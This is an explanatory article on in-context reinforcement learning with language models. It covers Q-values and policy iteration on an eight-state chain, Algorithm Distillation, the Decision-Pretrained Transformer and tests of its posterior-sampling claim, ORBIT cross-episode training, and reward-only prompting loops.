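# In-context reinforcement learning with pretrained language models: asking for state-action values instead of actions

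## Reinforcement learning without changing the model's weights

In-context reinforcement learning improves a model's performance at a task by placing rewarded experience in its input, while its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, stay fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights, or some other stored numbers, as experience comes in. In the in-context version, a program records earlier attempts and the rewards they earned, then copies some of that record into the next prompt, and the model acts differently because its input has changed.

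Such a program can use a pretrained language model in two ways. It can ask the model what to do next, or it can use the model's answers to estimate how much reward each available action would eventually bring, and then take the action with the highest estimate. In reinforcement learning, the estimated quantity is called the state-action value, or Q-value. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, the best-known method for learning these values, in 1989.

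### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s, a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state.

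A small task with eight states in a row, numbered 0 to 7, can illustrate all the definitions. The agent can move left, move right or "try goal". Trying the goal ends the episode (one attempt at the task) and gives a reward of 1 in state 4 and 0 in any other state. Moving gives no reward. The episode also ends after eight steps. The discount factor is 0.8. Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022) used this task in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* to test In-Context Policy Iteration, a method in which a language model simulates future steps.

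A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always move right" is a policy, and so is "pick one of the three actions at random". An agent that follows a policy through an episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step on, with later rewards counted less:

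$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The second form matters later, because it splits a return into one reward and the return that follows it.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts when it is delayed. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so in the chain every action has zero value except trying the goal in state 4. With $\gamma = 1$ delay doesn't matter, so in state 2 moving left has the same value as moving right, since the agent can reach state 4 either way. A factor of 0.8 favours the shorter route. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. Under this interpretation, a factor of 0.8 means that an agent in the chain acts as if each step had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

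### Values, and the policy they belong to

The state value is the expected return from a state when the agent follows policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything left to chance, with $\pi$ choosing the actions. The state-action value, written $Q_\pi(s, a)$, fixes the first action and leaves the rest to the policy. It is the average return of an agent that begins in state $s$ with action $a$ and lets $\pi$ choose every later action.

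The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A_\pi(s, a) = Q_\pi(s, a) - V_\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better the action is than what the policy gets on average in that state. The advantages in a state always sum to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

Now put the agent in state 2 and let it play as well as possible after its first move.

- If it moves right, it reaches state 3, moves right again and tries the goal in state 4. The reward of 1 arrives on the third action, after two steps of discounting, so the value is $0.8^2 = 0.64$.
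- If it moves left, it has to come back. The reward arrives on the fifth action, and the value is $0.8^4 = 0.4096$, or about 0.41.
- If it tries the goal at once, the episode ends with nothing, and the value is 0.

The eight-step limit does not affect these figures as long as at least five steps remain. The best policy moves right, so the state value is 0.64. The advantages are 0 for moving right, about −0.23 for moving left and −0.64 for trying the goal. No action has a positive advantage under the best policy.

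Suppose instead that the agent follows a policy that always tries the goal on its next move. If it moves right from state 2, it reaches state 3, tries the goal there and gets nothing. Moving right from state 2 is now worth 0, even though the chain is the same, because the agent behaves differently after the first move. The value of an action therefore depends on what the agent will do next. If a prompt asks a language model for the value of an action without stating the later policy, 0.64, 0 or a value in between could be correct.

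### Policy iteration

Values are useful because they show how to improve a policy. Policy iteration alternates two steps. The evaluation step works out the values of the current policy. The improvement step builds a new policy that acts greedily on those values, which means that in every state it takes the action with the highest state-action value:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s, a)$$

The cycle then repeats with the new policy's values. If the values are exact, the new policy is never worse than the old one in any state. A finite task has finitely many policies that pick one action per state (the chain has $3^8 = 6{,}561$), so the process eventually reaches an optimal policy and stops.

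The agent needs four policy improvements on the chain. Its starting policy tries the goal in every state, and when actions have equal value, the agent keeps its current choice. The table gives the state values of each policy.

| Policy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always try goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 improvement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
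| After 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| After 3 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| After 4 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

In the first round, the policy can improve only in the states next to state 4. From state 3, moving right and then trying the goal has a value of 0.8, while the other actions have a value of 0. The policy can improve in state 2 only in the next round, because moving to state 3 leads to a reward only once the policy moves right from there. Each round extends good behaviour by one state in each direction until it reaches the ends of the chain.

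The guarantee depends on exact values. An agent with rough estimates can follow the same cycle, but its greedy choice will sometimes favour an action only because the estimate for that action is too high.

### Two ways to estimate a value

Filling in the table required knowing all the chain's rules. An agent usually has only its own experience, and there are two basic ways to estimate values from it.

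Monte Carlo estimation averages observed returns. To estimate the value of moving right from state 2, the agent looks up the occasions when it did so and averages what followed. Say there were three. In one episode it went straight to state 4 and tried the goal, for a return of 0.64. In another it overshot to state 5 and came back, for 0.41. In the third it tried the goal too early, for 0. The average is 0.35, which is a reasonable estimate for the clumsy policy that produced those episodes and far too low for best play. The agent can also keep a running estimate and move it part of the way towards each new return, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the step:

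$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \eta\,[G_t - Q(s, a)]$$

A return is the sum of many uncertain rewards, so its average over a few episodes is noisy. The agent also has to wait for an episode to end before learning from it.

Bootstrapping avoids the wait. It takes one observed reward and fills in the rest of the return with the current estimate for the next state. The justification is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which for the best policy reads

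$$Q^*(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. For any other policy, the average over that policy's actions replaces the maximum. Q-learning turns the equation into an update that the agent applies after every single step. The observed reward and the best current estimate in the next state together give a target $y$, and the old estimate moves part of the way towards it:

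$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b), \qquad Q(s, a) \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\,Q(s, a) + \eta\,y$$

Suppose every estimate starts at 0, $\eta = 1$, and in each of three episodes the agent starts in state 2, moves right twice, and tries the goal. After the first episode, only trying the goal in state 4 has a nonzero estimate, which is 1. In the second episode, the estimate for moving right from state 3 becomes $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. In the third, the estimate for moving right from state 2 becomes $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The reward affects estimates one step further back in each episode, whereas a Monte Carlo estimate for moving right from state 2 would be 0.64 after the first episode.

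Q-learning has an advantage when the agent plays badly. Suppose that in a fourth episode the agent moves right from state 2 and then tries the goal in state 3. A Monte Carlo average now includes a 0. The Q-learning estimate stays at 0.64 because its target uses the best known action in state 3, whatever the agent did there. Q-learning can therefore estimate the values of the best policy from records of much worse policies. With a table of values, it converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. A common way to keep trying every action is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value.

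Bootstrapping has its own weakness because every estimate depends on other estimates. An error in the estimate for state 3 passes into the estimate for state 2, and in a noisy task, taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. When a neural network replaces the table, the values can grow without limit. *Reinforcement Learning* attributes this instability to the combination of a function approximator such as a neural network, bootstrapped targets, and data from a policy other than the one the agent is learning about.

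### In-context learning and frozen models

All of these methods learn by overwriting stored numbers, either in a table or in the weights of a network. A language model can instead improve at a task using examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They wrote solved examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, as many as it could hold, and had the model continue with an unsolved one. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning and contrasted it with fine-tuning, which changes the weights by continuing training on thousands of examples or more. They left open whether the model learns a new task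 from the examples or recognises one from its training.

A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while it is in use. It was trained at length beforehand, and that training may or may not have included anything like its current task.

In-context reinforcement learning replaces solved examples with the model's own attempts. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) contrasts in-context learning, which supplies correct demonstrations, with the reinforcement version, in which the model produces an answer, sees the reward it earned and has to work out from that what to do differently. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the resulting policy as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q$ for the task description and $C_t$ for the context at attempt $t$, built from the earlier trajectories and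 their rewards. The weights are frozen, so the policy changes between attempts only because $C_t$ does, and removing that context restores the original policy. The context may contain the full record of earlier attempts or a summary, such as a few sentences of advice drawn from past failures.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) defines an online reinforcement learning algorithm as any mapping from histories to probabilities of actions. Q-learning with an $\epsilon$-greedy rule fits this definition because the history determines the table of values, and the table determines the probabilities. A frozen model with its history in the prompt fits it too, but so would a model that ignored every reward in its history or merely copied its last attempt. Only experiments can show whether the mapping inside a given model resembles reinforcement learning.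 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the qualified term "(apparent) reinforcement learning" for what happens in the context.

### Three questions for comparing systems

Some systems use a general language model without further training. Others first train a network on trajectories from many related tasks, so that it gets better at using trajectories that later appear in its context. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes networks trained to output good actions and networks trained to output good value predictions. The weights may be frozen during use in all of these systems, but what an improvement from context shows depends on the earlier training. If a network was trained on thousands of similar tasks, its improvement shows that the training worked, but is little evidence of what an off-the-shelf language model would do with the same trajectories.

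Methods differ in what they ask the model to output. In action prompting, the program gives a frozen model past experience and asks for the next action; in state 2 of the chain, a good answer is "right". In value prompting, the program uses the model's answers to estimate state-action values. It may ask for the value directly, in which case a good answer is near 0.64, or it may ask which state and reward follow a move to the right and calculate the return itself. Moeini and colleagues make a related distinction between control, which aims to find a policy that earns high reward, and policy evaluation, which estimates the values of a given policy. Value prompting uses policy evaluation as a means to control.

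When the prompt asks for an action, the program often uses the model's answer directly, but when it asks for state-action values, the program needs a rule for choosing an action from them. It may take the action with the highest value, add some random exploration, or use the values to adjust the probabilities that the model itself gives to each action.

The rule for choosing actions determines which errors in the estimates matter. If the estimates in state 2 are 0.90 for right, 0.50 for left and 0.10 for "try goal", all three are too high, but a greedy agent still moves right. Estimates of 0.60, 0.62 and 0 are closer to the true values overall, but a greedy agent would move left.

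## Training a model on trajectories so that it learns from its context

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A trajectory is a sequence too, so researchers can train a transformer on trajectories and use its predictions of the next action as a policy. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) did this with recordings of other agents' behaviour. Its network takes as input the return the user wants, followed by the past states and actions, and outputs an action that fits that return. It matched or beat the best methods that learn from fixed recordings without a model of the environment on Atari games, the OpenAI Gym control tasks and the Key-to-Door task.

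Decision Transformer does not improve over repeated attempts at a task. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the model's short context. On Atari, the context held 10 to 17 transitions (single steps, each with its state, action and reward), while one game can last thousands, so the context never held an earlier attempt together with a later one.

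### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of learning. Their method, Algorithm Distillation, has three stages:

1. A program picks a task at random from a large family and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it until the algorithm has found a good policy. The program saves every state, action and reward in order, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones. It repeats this for thousands of tasks.
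2. The program cuts stretches of consecutive steps out of these learning histories. A transformer trains on them by predicting each action from everything before it in the stretch.
3. The trained transformer starts a new task with an empty context and fixed weights. It picks an action, the program adds the action and its reward to the context, and the cycle repeats. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

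The training loss is the usual one for predicting sequences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step, and $o_t$ is the current observation. Rewards appear in the input but not in the loss, so the transformer uses them only as far as they help predict the source algorithm's next action.

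The rewards in the context help the transformer predict actions because the source algorithm responds to them. In the eight-state chain, for example, the rewarding state might differ from task to task. If the source algorithm tries the goal in states 2 and 3 and gets nothing, then tries it in state 5 and gets 1, it heads for state 5 more often in the next episodes. A transformer that ignored the rewards would miss that shift. To predict it, the transformer has to infer both the current policy and how the algorithm will change it.

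The context must therefore span several episodes. Within one episode the source algorithm's policy barely changes, so a network that sees only part of an episode can predict well by continuing the same behaviour. When a task gives a reward only at the goal, the network also needs earlier episodes to infer where the goal is. Laskin and colleagues trained versions with different context lengths and found the first signs of learning with a context of about one episode, while near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes.

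Their test tasks hide the goal, so that no policy can do well without trial and error:

- In Dark Room, the agent moves on a 9×9 grid for 20 steps and sees only its own coordinates. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal square. A harder version has a 17×17 grid and rewards the agent once.
- In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which makes $81^2 = 6{,}561$ possible tasks.
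- In Watermaze, it searches a three-dimensional pool for a hidden platform and sees only images.

The training data contained 2,000 learning histories for each kind of dark room and 4,000 for Watermaze. Laskin and colleagues compared Algorithm Distillation with RL², an older method that uses reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to earn reward over several episodes. They treated RL²'s final score as a rough upper limit. Algorithm Distillation matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it on Watermaze, although RL² had trained in the environments for a billion steps and the transformer had trained only on recorded histories.

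To isolate what the learning histories contribute, Laskin and colleagues trained the same architecture, with the same long context, on expert trajectories only. In Dark Room and Watermaze, this network's performance stayed flat or got worse over the episodes. Its training data contained no examples of an agent searching, so it had no behaviour to imitate when the context didn't yet show where the goal was. When the context already held episodes from partway through the source algorithm's training, the expert-trained network stayed at about that level of performance, while Algorithm Distillation improved until it was nearly optimal.

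The transformer also learned in fewer steps than the algorithm it had imitated. Part of this gain comes from how Laskin and colleagues counted steps. The source algorithms pooled experience from 16 or 100 copies of the agent running in parallel, while the transformer imitated the record of a single copy. But the transformer also needed fewer steps than a source that ran only one copy, when the training data kept only every tenth episode. The improvement from one recorded episode to the next is then about ten times as large, and the transformer learns to improve by that larger amount. The source algorithms, which used a separate network for every task, still reached slightly higher final performance.

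Algorithm Distillation needs many related tasks. On Dark Key-to-Door, networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in new ones. Networks trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. Algorithm Distillation also needs short episodes, because several must fit in the context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) eases this limit with a second transformer that compresses old history into a fixed number of summary vectors. The transformer that chooses actions reads the summary and the most recent steps, and matches the final performance of the standard method with a much smaller context.

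### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

A network that imitates a learner's next action will turn poor play in its context into slightly better play. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) instead trains a network, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to predict the best action directly. Each training example comes from one task and has three parts: a set $D$ of transitions, a query state, and a label, which is the best action in that state. In the chain, $D$ might contain failed attempts in states 2 and 3 and a successful one in state 5. If the query is state 2, the label is "right".

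The network $M_\theta$ outputs a probability for each action, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{j} \log M_\theta\big(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\big)$$

where $a^\star$ is the best action and $D_j$ is the first $j$ transitions of $D$. Summing over $j$ trains the network to answer from little evidence as well as from a lot. The transitions can come from an agent that moves at random, because the label supplies the good behaviour.

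Users can run the trained network in two ways. Offline, they give it a fixed set of transitions from a new task, and it takes the most probable action in each state. Online, the set starts empty, the network samples each action from its output probabilities, and users add each finished episode to the set. Sampling makes the agent explore when it has little evidence, because the probabilities are spread over many actions. As evidence builds up, the probabilities concentrate on one action.

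Lee and colleagues first tested the network on bandits. A bandit is a task with a single state, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, each with its own average reward. Performance is usually measured by regret, here the total shortfall in expected reward compared with always picking the best arm. With five arms and noisy rewards, the network's regret matched that of two classical exploration algorithms. These were the upper confidence bound algorithm, which adds a bonus to arms it has rarely tried, and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average for each arm at random and picks the arm with the highest draw.

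In another experiment, ten arms shared a hidden structure, so pulling one arm also gave information about the others. The training contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignores this structure. The network did much better than that algorithm, and nearly as well as a specialised algorithm that receives the structure in advance. Since the contexts didn't show how to use the structure, the network must have learned this from the labels, which reflect the structure across thousands of tasks.

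Their Dark Room was a 10×10 grid with 100-step episodes, 80 goals for training and 20 new ones for testing. Given random play that earned an average total reward of 1.1, the network produced a policy that earned 61.5. If the random play included a step onto the goal, the network went straight there. In a variant that scrambled the effects of the movement actions, it worked out all 20 new scrambles from 100 random steps each. It also solved Miniworld, a room with image inputs and four coloured boxes, one of which is the target. All four possible Miniworld tasks were in the training data, so this result shows that the network can use images but doesn't test whether it can handle new tasks.

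In Dark Room, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned faster than Algorithm Distillation, and its advantage was clearest when the context held random play. Lee and colleagues explain that Algorithm Distillation infers a better policy than the one in its context, but that the inferred policy may still be poor. The comparison may understate how well Algorithm Distillation can learn, because both networks had a context of 100 steps, or one episode, and Laskin and colleagues had needed a context of two to four episodes for near-optimal learning.

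The Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs the best action as a label for each training example. In a grid with a known goal, a few lines of code can compute that action, but for most tasks it is unknown. As a substitute, Lee and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of the 80 training tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used its actions as labels and its recorded play as contexts. The resulting network did about as well as the one trained on the best actions, and better than Algorithm Distillation. Both methods can therefore learn from a finished reinforcement learning run on each training task, though Algorithm Distillation uses the whole run and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer takes its labels from the end.

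In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) have since trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer on hundreds of tasks from different domains. The model outperformed earlier large-scale versions of Algorithm Distillation on tasks outside the training set, both online and offline.

Both methods output actions, although some other trained models also output values. Their output can show that the network prefers moving right in state 2, but it gives no estimate to compare with the true value of 0.64. The networks were also small and had not been trained on text. Laskin and colleagues used a four-layer transformer, as did Lee and colleagues.

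### The claim of posterior sampling

To explain why their network explores well, Lee and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, it behaves exactly like posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. A posterior sampler starts with a prior, a probability for each task it might face. It updates these probabilities with the transitions it has seen, draws one task at random according to the updated probabilities, and follows the best policy for that task for one episode. Theorists have proved good bounds on its regret, but the update usually takes too much computation to be practical.

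The chain shows why a trained network could match a posterior sampler. Suppose that each of the eight states is equally likely to be the rewarding one, and that the context shows failed tries in states 2 and 3. That leaves six equally likely candidates. An agent in state 2 should move right for four of them (states 4 to 7) and left for the other two (0 and 1), so a posterior sampler moves right with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3. Among training examples with this same context and query state, two thirds are labeled "right" and one third "left". The training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these frequencies, so a perfectly trained network also outputs 2/3 and 1/3, doing the Bayesian calculation without representing a prior or a posterior.

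In tasks with several steps, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer can act differently from a posterior sampler. If the agent moves right to state 3, a posterior sampler that has drawn a goal on the right keeps going, but the transformer treats state 3 as a fresh query and turns back with probability 1/3. The theorem therefore covers a modified network. Its input also includes the states and actions of the current episode, and its training treats those actions as optimal. The move to the right then rules out states 0 and 1 as goals, so this network also keeps going right. Lee and colleagues call the network in their experiments "a convenient approximation" of this one. The two are identical for bandits, where every episode is one step long.

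The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the network fits the training distribution exactly, for every possible input. The second is that whatever chose the actions in the context knew only what the context shows. Random play meets this condition, and so does play by a learning algorithm. Expert demonstrations do not, because the expert's choices leak information about the goal. If the assumptions hold, known results for posterior sampling carry over. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most of the order of

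$$\mathcal{C}\,H^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal{C}$ measures how much more likely any task is in testing than it was in training. The total grows with the square root of $K$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

### Testing the claim

A real network has limited size and finite training data, so it won't fit the training distribution exactly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks behave like posterior samplers anyway. They used a broad definition. A network counts as a posterior sampler if its action probabilities can be written as

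$$\pi(a \mid D) = \int \mathcal{K}(a \mid \vartheta)\; p(\vartheta \mid D)\, d\vartheta$$

where $\vartheta$ stands for the unknown properties of the task, $p(\vartheta \mid D)$ for the posterior under some prior, and $\mathcal{K}$ for some fixed rule that turns a task into action probabilities. Any prior and any rule will do. From this they derived two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet.

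The first is sufficient-statistic invariance. In a simple bandit, the number of times the agent pulled an arm and the sum of the rewards contain all the information the context gives about that arm's average. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 support the same conclusions in any order, and so do three rewards of 0.5 if the noise level is known. A posterior sampler must therefore give the same action probabilities for all these contexts. Chen and colleagues altered contexts in two ways that preserve the counts and sums, sorting the pulls by reward and replacing each arm's rewards with their average plus noise that sums to zero.

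The second condition is the martingale property. Suppose an agent gives arm 3 a 40% chance of being the best. It can imagine the next hundred pulls, drawing their rewards from its own predictions, and work out what chance it would then give arm 3. Some of these imagined futures raise the figure and others lower it, but their average must be 40%. Otherwise the agent could foresee which way its own opinion would move, and should have moved already. In symbols, for a continuation of $m$ further pulls that the network generates itself,

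$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n\big] = \pi(a \mid D_n)$$

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer doesn't predict rewards, so it can't generate such continuations. Chen and colleagues built two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in a record of Thompson sampling, which makes it closer to Algorithm Distillation.

They ran the tests on three kinds of bandit: arms with normally distributed rewards, arms that pay 0 or 1, and arms with a shared linear structure. All three networks failed every test of sufficient-statistic invariance, at every context length from 25 to 500 pulls. DPT′ failed every martingale test. GDPT failed all but two, both on the arms that pay 0 or 1, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Sensitivity to the order of the context does not explain the failures. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and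 DPT′ so that order could not affect them, both networks still failed the reward-replacement tests, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

With normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, even though the two assigned different probabilities to the actions. Good exploration is therefore weak evidence that a network performs Bayesian inference.

It is harder to say how far the networks are from posterior sampling. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect a very small systematic difference, and the p-values (many below $10^{-300}$) are strong evidence that a difference exists but don't measure its size. Training would also almost never produce sorted contexts, so a network could fail on them and still be nearly Bayesian on ordinary data. The martingale test avoids this problem because the network generates its own continuations, but it has another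 flaw for DPT′. DPT′ learned rewards only for best arms, so it predicts an arm's reward as if that arm were the best. Such rewards are too high when fed back as ordinary observations, and even a perfectly trained DPT′ would probably drift. GDPT's failures are stronger evidence because it trained on ordinary pulls. They count against the exact equivalence in the theorem, but an approximate equivalence is still possible.

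### Training a language model by reinforcement learning across episodes

Unlike the small networks, a pretrained language model already has general knowledge and some ability to reason. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* introduced ORBIT, a procedure that trains such a model further to learn from its own attempts. ORBIT started from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

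In each round of training, the model plays the same game three times in a row, with the full transcript of the earlier episodes in its context. Its reward is the number of episodes in which it succeeded. For each game the program collects four such three-episode runs and compares them:

$$\hat{A}^{(k)} = R^{(k)} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R^{(j)}$$

If the four runs had 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, their scores are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Training then makes every action in the last run more likely and every action in the first run less likely. The score serves as an advantage, but it compares whole runs, and the procedure never estimates the value of a state or an action.

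Because the score counts successes over all three episodes, training can reinforce a move in the first episode that reaches a dead end. The move earns no reward by itself, but if it helps the model find the way in the second and third episodes, it belongs to a high-scoring run and becomes more likely. Training on single episodes would not reinforce the move for helping in later episodes.

The models trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They were tested on two games the models had not trained on, a maze in which the player sees only adjacent squares and Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden sequence from hints. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate in the third episode with the rates for the same model without training and after ordinary reinforcement learning on single episodes of the same five training games.

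| Game | Untrained | Single-episode training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

In the maze, most of the gain over the untrained model also came from single-episode training. In Mastermind, single-episode training made the model slightly worse, and the whole gain depended on training across episodes. Unlike the single-episode model, the ORBIT model improved from each episode to the next in both games. The 14-billion-weight model matched the average score across the two games of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which has since been superseded. Larger models gained most in the third episode and little in the first. The size comparison overstates the performance of every model, because it used the checkpoint of each that had the highest third-episode success.

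These results show that a language model can learn a general habit of using earlier attempts. They are weaker evidence about whether it learns from rewards. A failed attempt at the maze leaves a partial map in the transcript, and every guess in Mastermind brings a hint, so a model could improve by reading these observations and ignoring whether it had won. The horizon was also short, because the Qwen3 context of 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) limited training to three episodes, with at most nine moves each in the maze and three guesses each in Mastermind.

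Related systems differ mainly in what they reward. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts only the reward of the final episode, so the agent can spend all the earlier ones exploring. It also extends the method to games against other agents. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) has the model write reflections on its earlier attempts, and reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on the simulated shop Webshop.

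### Fine-tuning a language model on optimal trajectories

Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, used supervised learning to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They wrote trajectories as text, with a labelled observation, action and reward for each step, and trained the model to continue that text. In their main experiments, every training trajectory came from an optimal or near-optimal policy for its task. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights.

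The main task is to operate a machine with ten energy levels, from 0 to 9. Working earns a reward in proportion to the current level and may use up energy. Charging reduces the reward by 0.02 and may restore energy. The chance that the level changes varies between tasks, so the best balance between working and charging also varies. At test time, the model reads two trajectories of optimal play in the new task, then always takes the action to which it gives the highest probability. The table shows the share of the optimal reward that each policy missed, for three episode lengths, after training on 3,200 tasks.

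| Policy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 57.6% | 49.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 15.9% | 31.1% | 43.2% |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 3% | 15% | 15% |

At 15 steps, before fine-tuning, the model was barely better than random even when given two optimal examples. Fine-tuning cut its shortfall by almost two thirds. The fine-tuned model kept its advantage over the smaller Decision-Pretrained Transformer when the agent saw only noisy readings of the energy level. With readings that were right 80% of the time, its shortfall was about 10%, compared with about 25% for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. However, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's training contexts in this comparison came from optimal play, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained it on random or mixed interactions.

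Zhang and colleagues also offer a theory in which a simplified attention layer estimates state-action values from its context. That layer is trained on correct optimal values, and its context also contains such values, whereas the Llama model's data contained only observations, actions and rewards. The theory therefore does not show that the fine-tuned model computes values internally.

The method needs optimal trajectories both for training and in the prompt for every new task. For the 10×10 Dark Room, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of 10 optimal and 100 random trajectories per goal. The fine-tuned model scored about 87 points on new goals, where perfect play scores 92. But its context contained optimal trajectories, so it only had to follow them to the hidden goal. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer scored 61.5, but it had to find the goal from random play. When Zhang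 and colleagues put random trajectories of the energy task into the prompt instead, the fine-tuned model's shortfall at five steps rose from about 3% to 20%, which is worse than the untrained model's result with optimal examples. At 10 and 15 steps it rose from about 15% to 20%. At the shortest length, the model had mostly learned to copy good demonstrations, and it gained much less from experience that contained mistakes.

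## Asking a frozen model for the next action, and whether it uses the rewards

Action prompting means asking an ordinary frozen language model what to do next, without the extra training. Brooks and colleagues used it only as a baseline for In-Context Policy Iteration, but other researchers have built whole systems on it.

In the eight-state chain, the prompt might contain an episode in which the agent tried the goal in state 3 and earned 0, followed by one in which it tried the goal in state 4 and earned 1. A model that uses the rewards should head for state 4. A model that ignores them might also head there, either because the successful episode came last in the prompt or because the model tends to copy what it has been shown. Researchers have altered the rewards to distinguish these explanations and have reached opposite conclusions.

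### A loop with a number as the only feedback

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reduced action prompting to a short loop:

1. The program builds a prompt from the task description, the earlier attempts with their rewards, and a short instruction.
2. The model makes a new attempt.
3. A reward function scores the attempt. The score can come from the environment, from a fixed rule, or from the same language model under a different prompt.
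4. The program stores the attempt and its score, with the word "Reward" in front of the number, and returns to step 1.

The instruction tells the model either to explore, by giving a response completely different from every earlier attempt, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to give a response that can earn a higher reward. In one version of the method, the program alternates between the two instructions. In another, every prompt offers both options and the model picks one.

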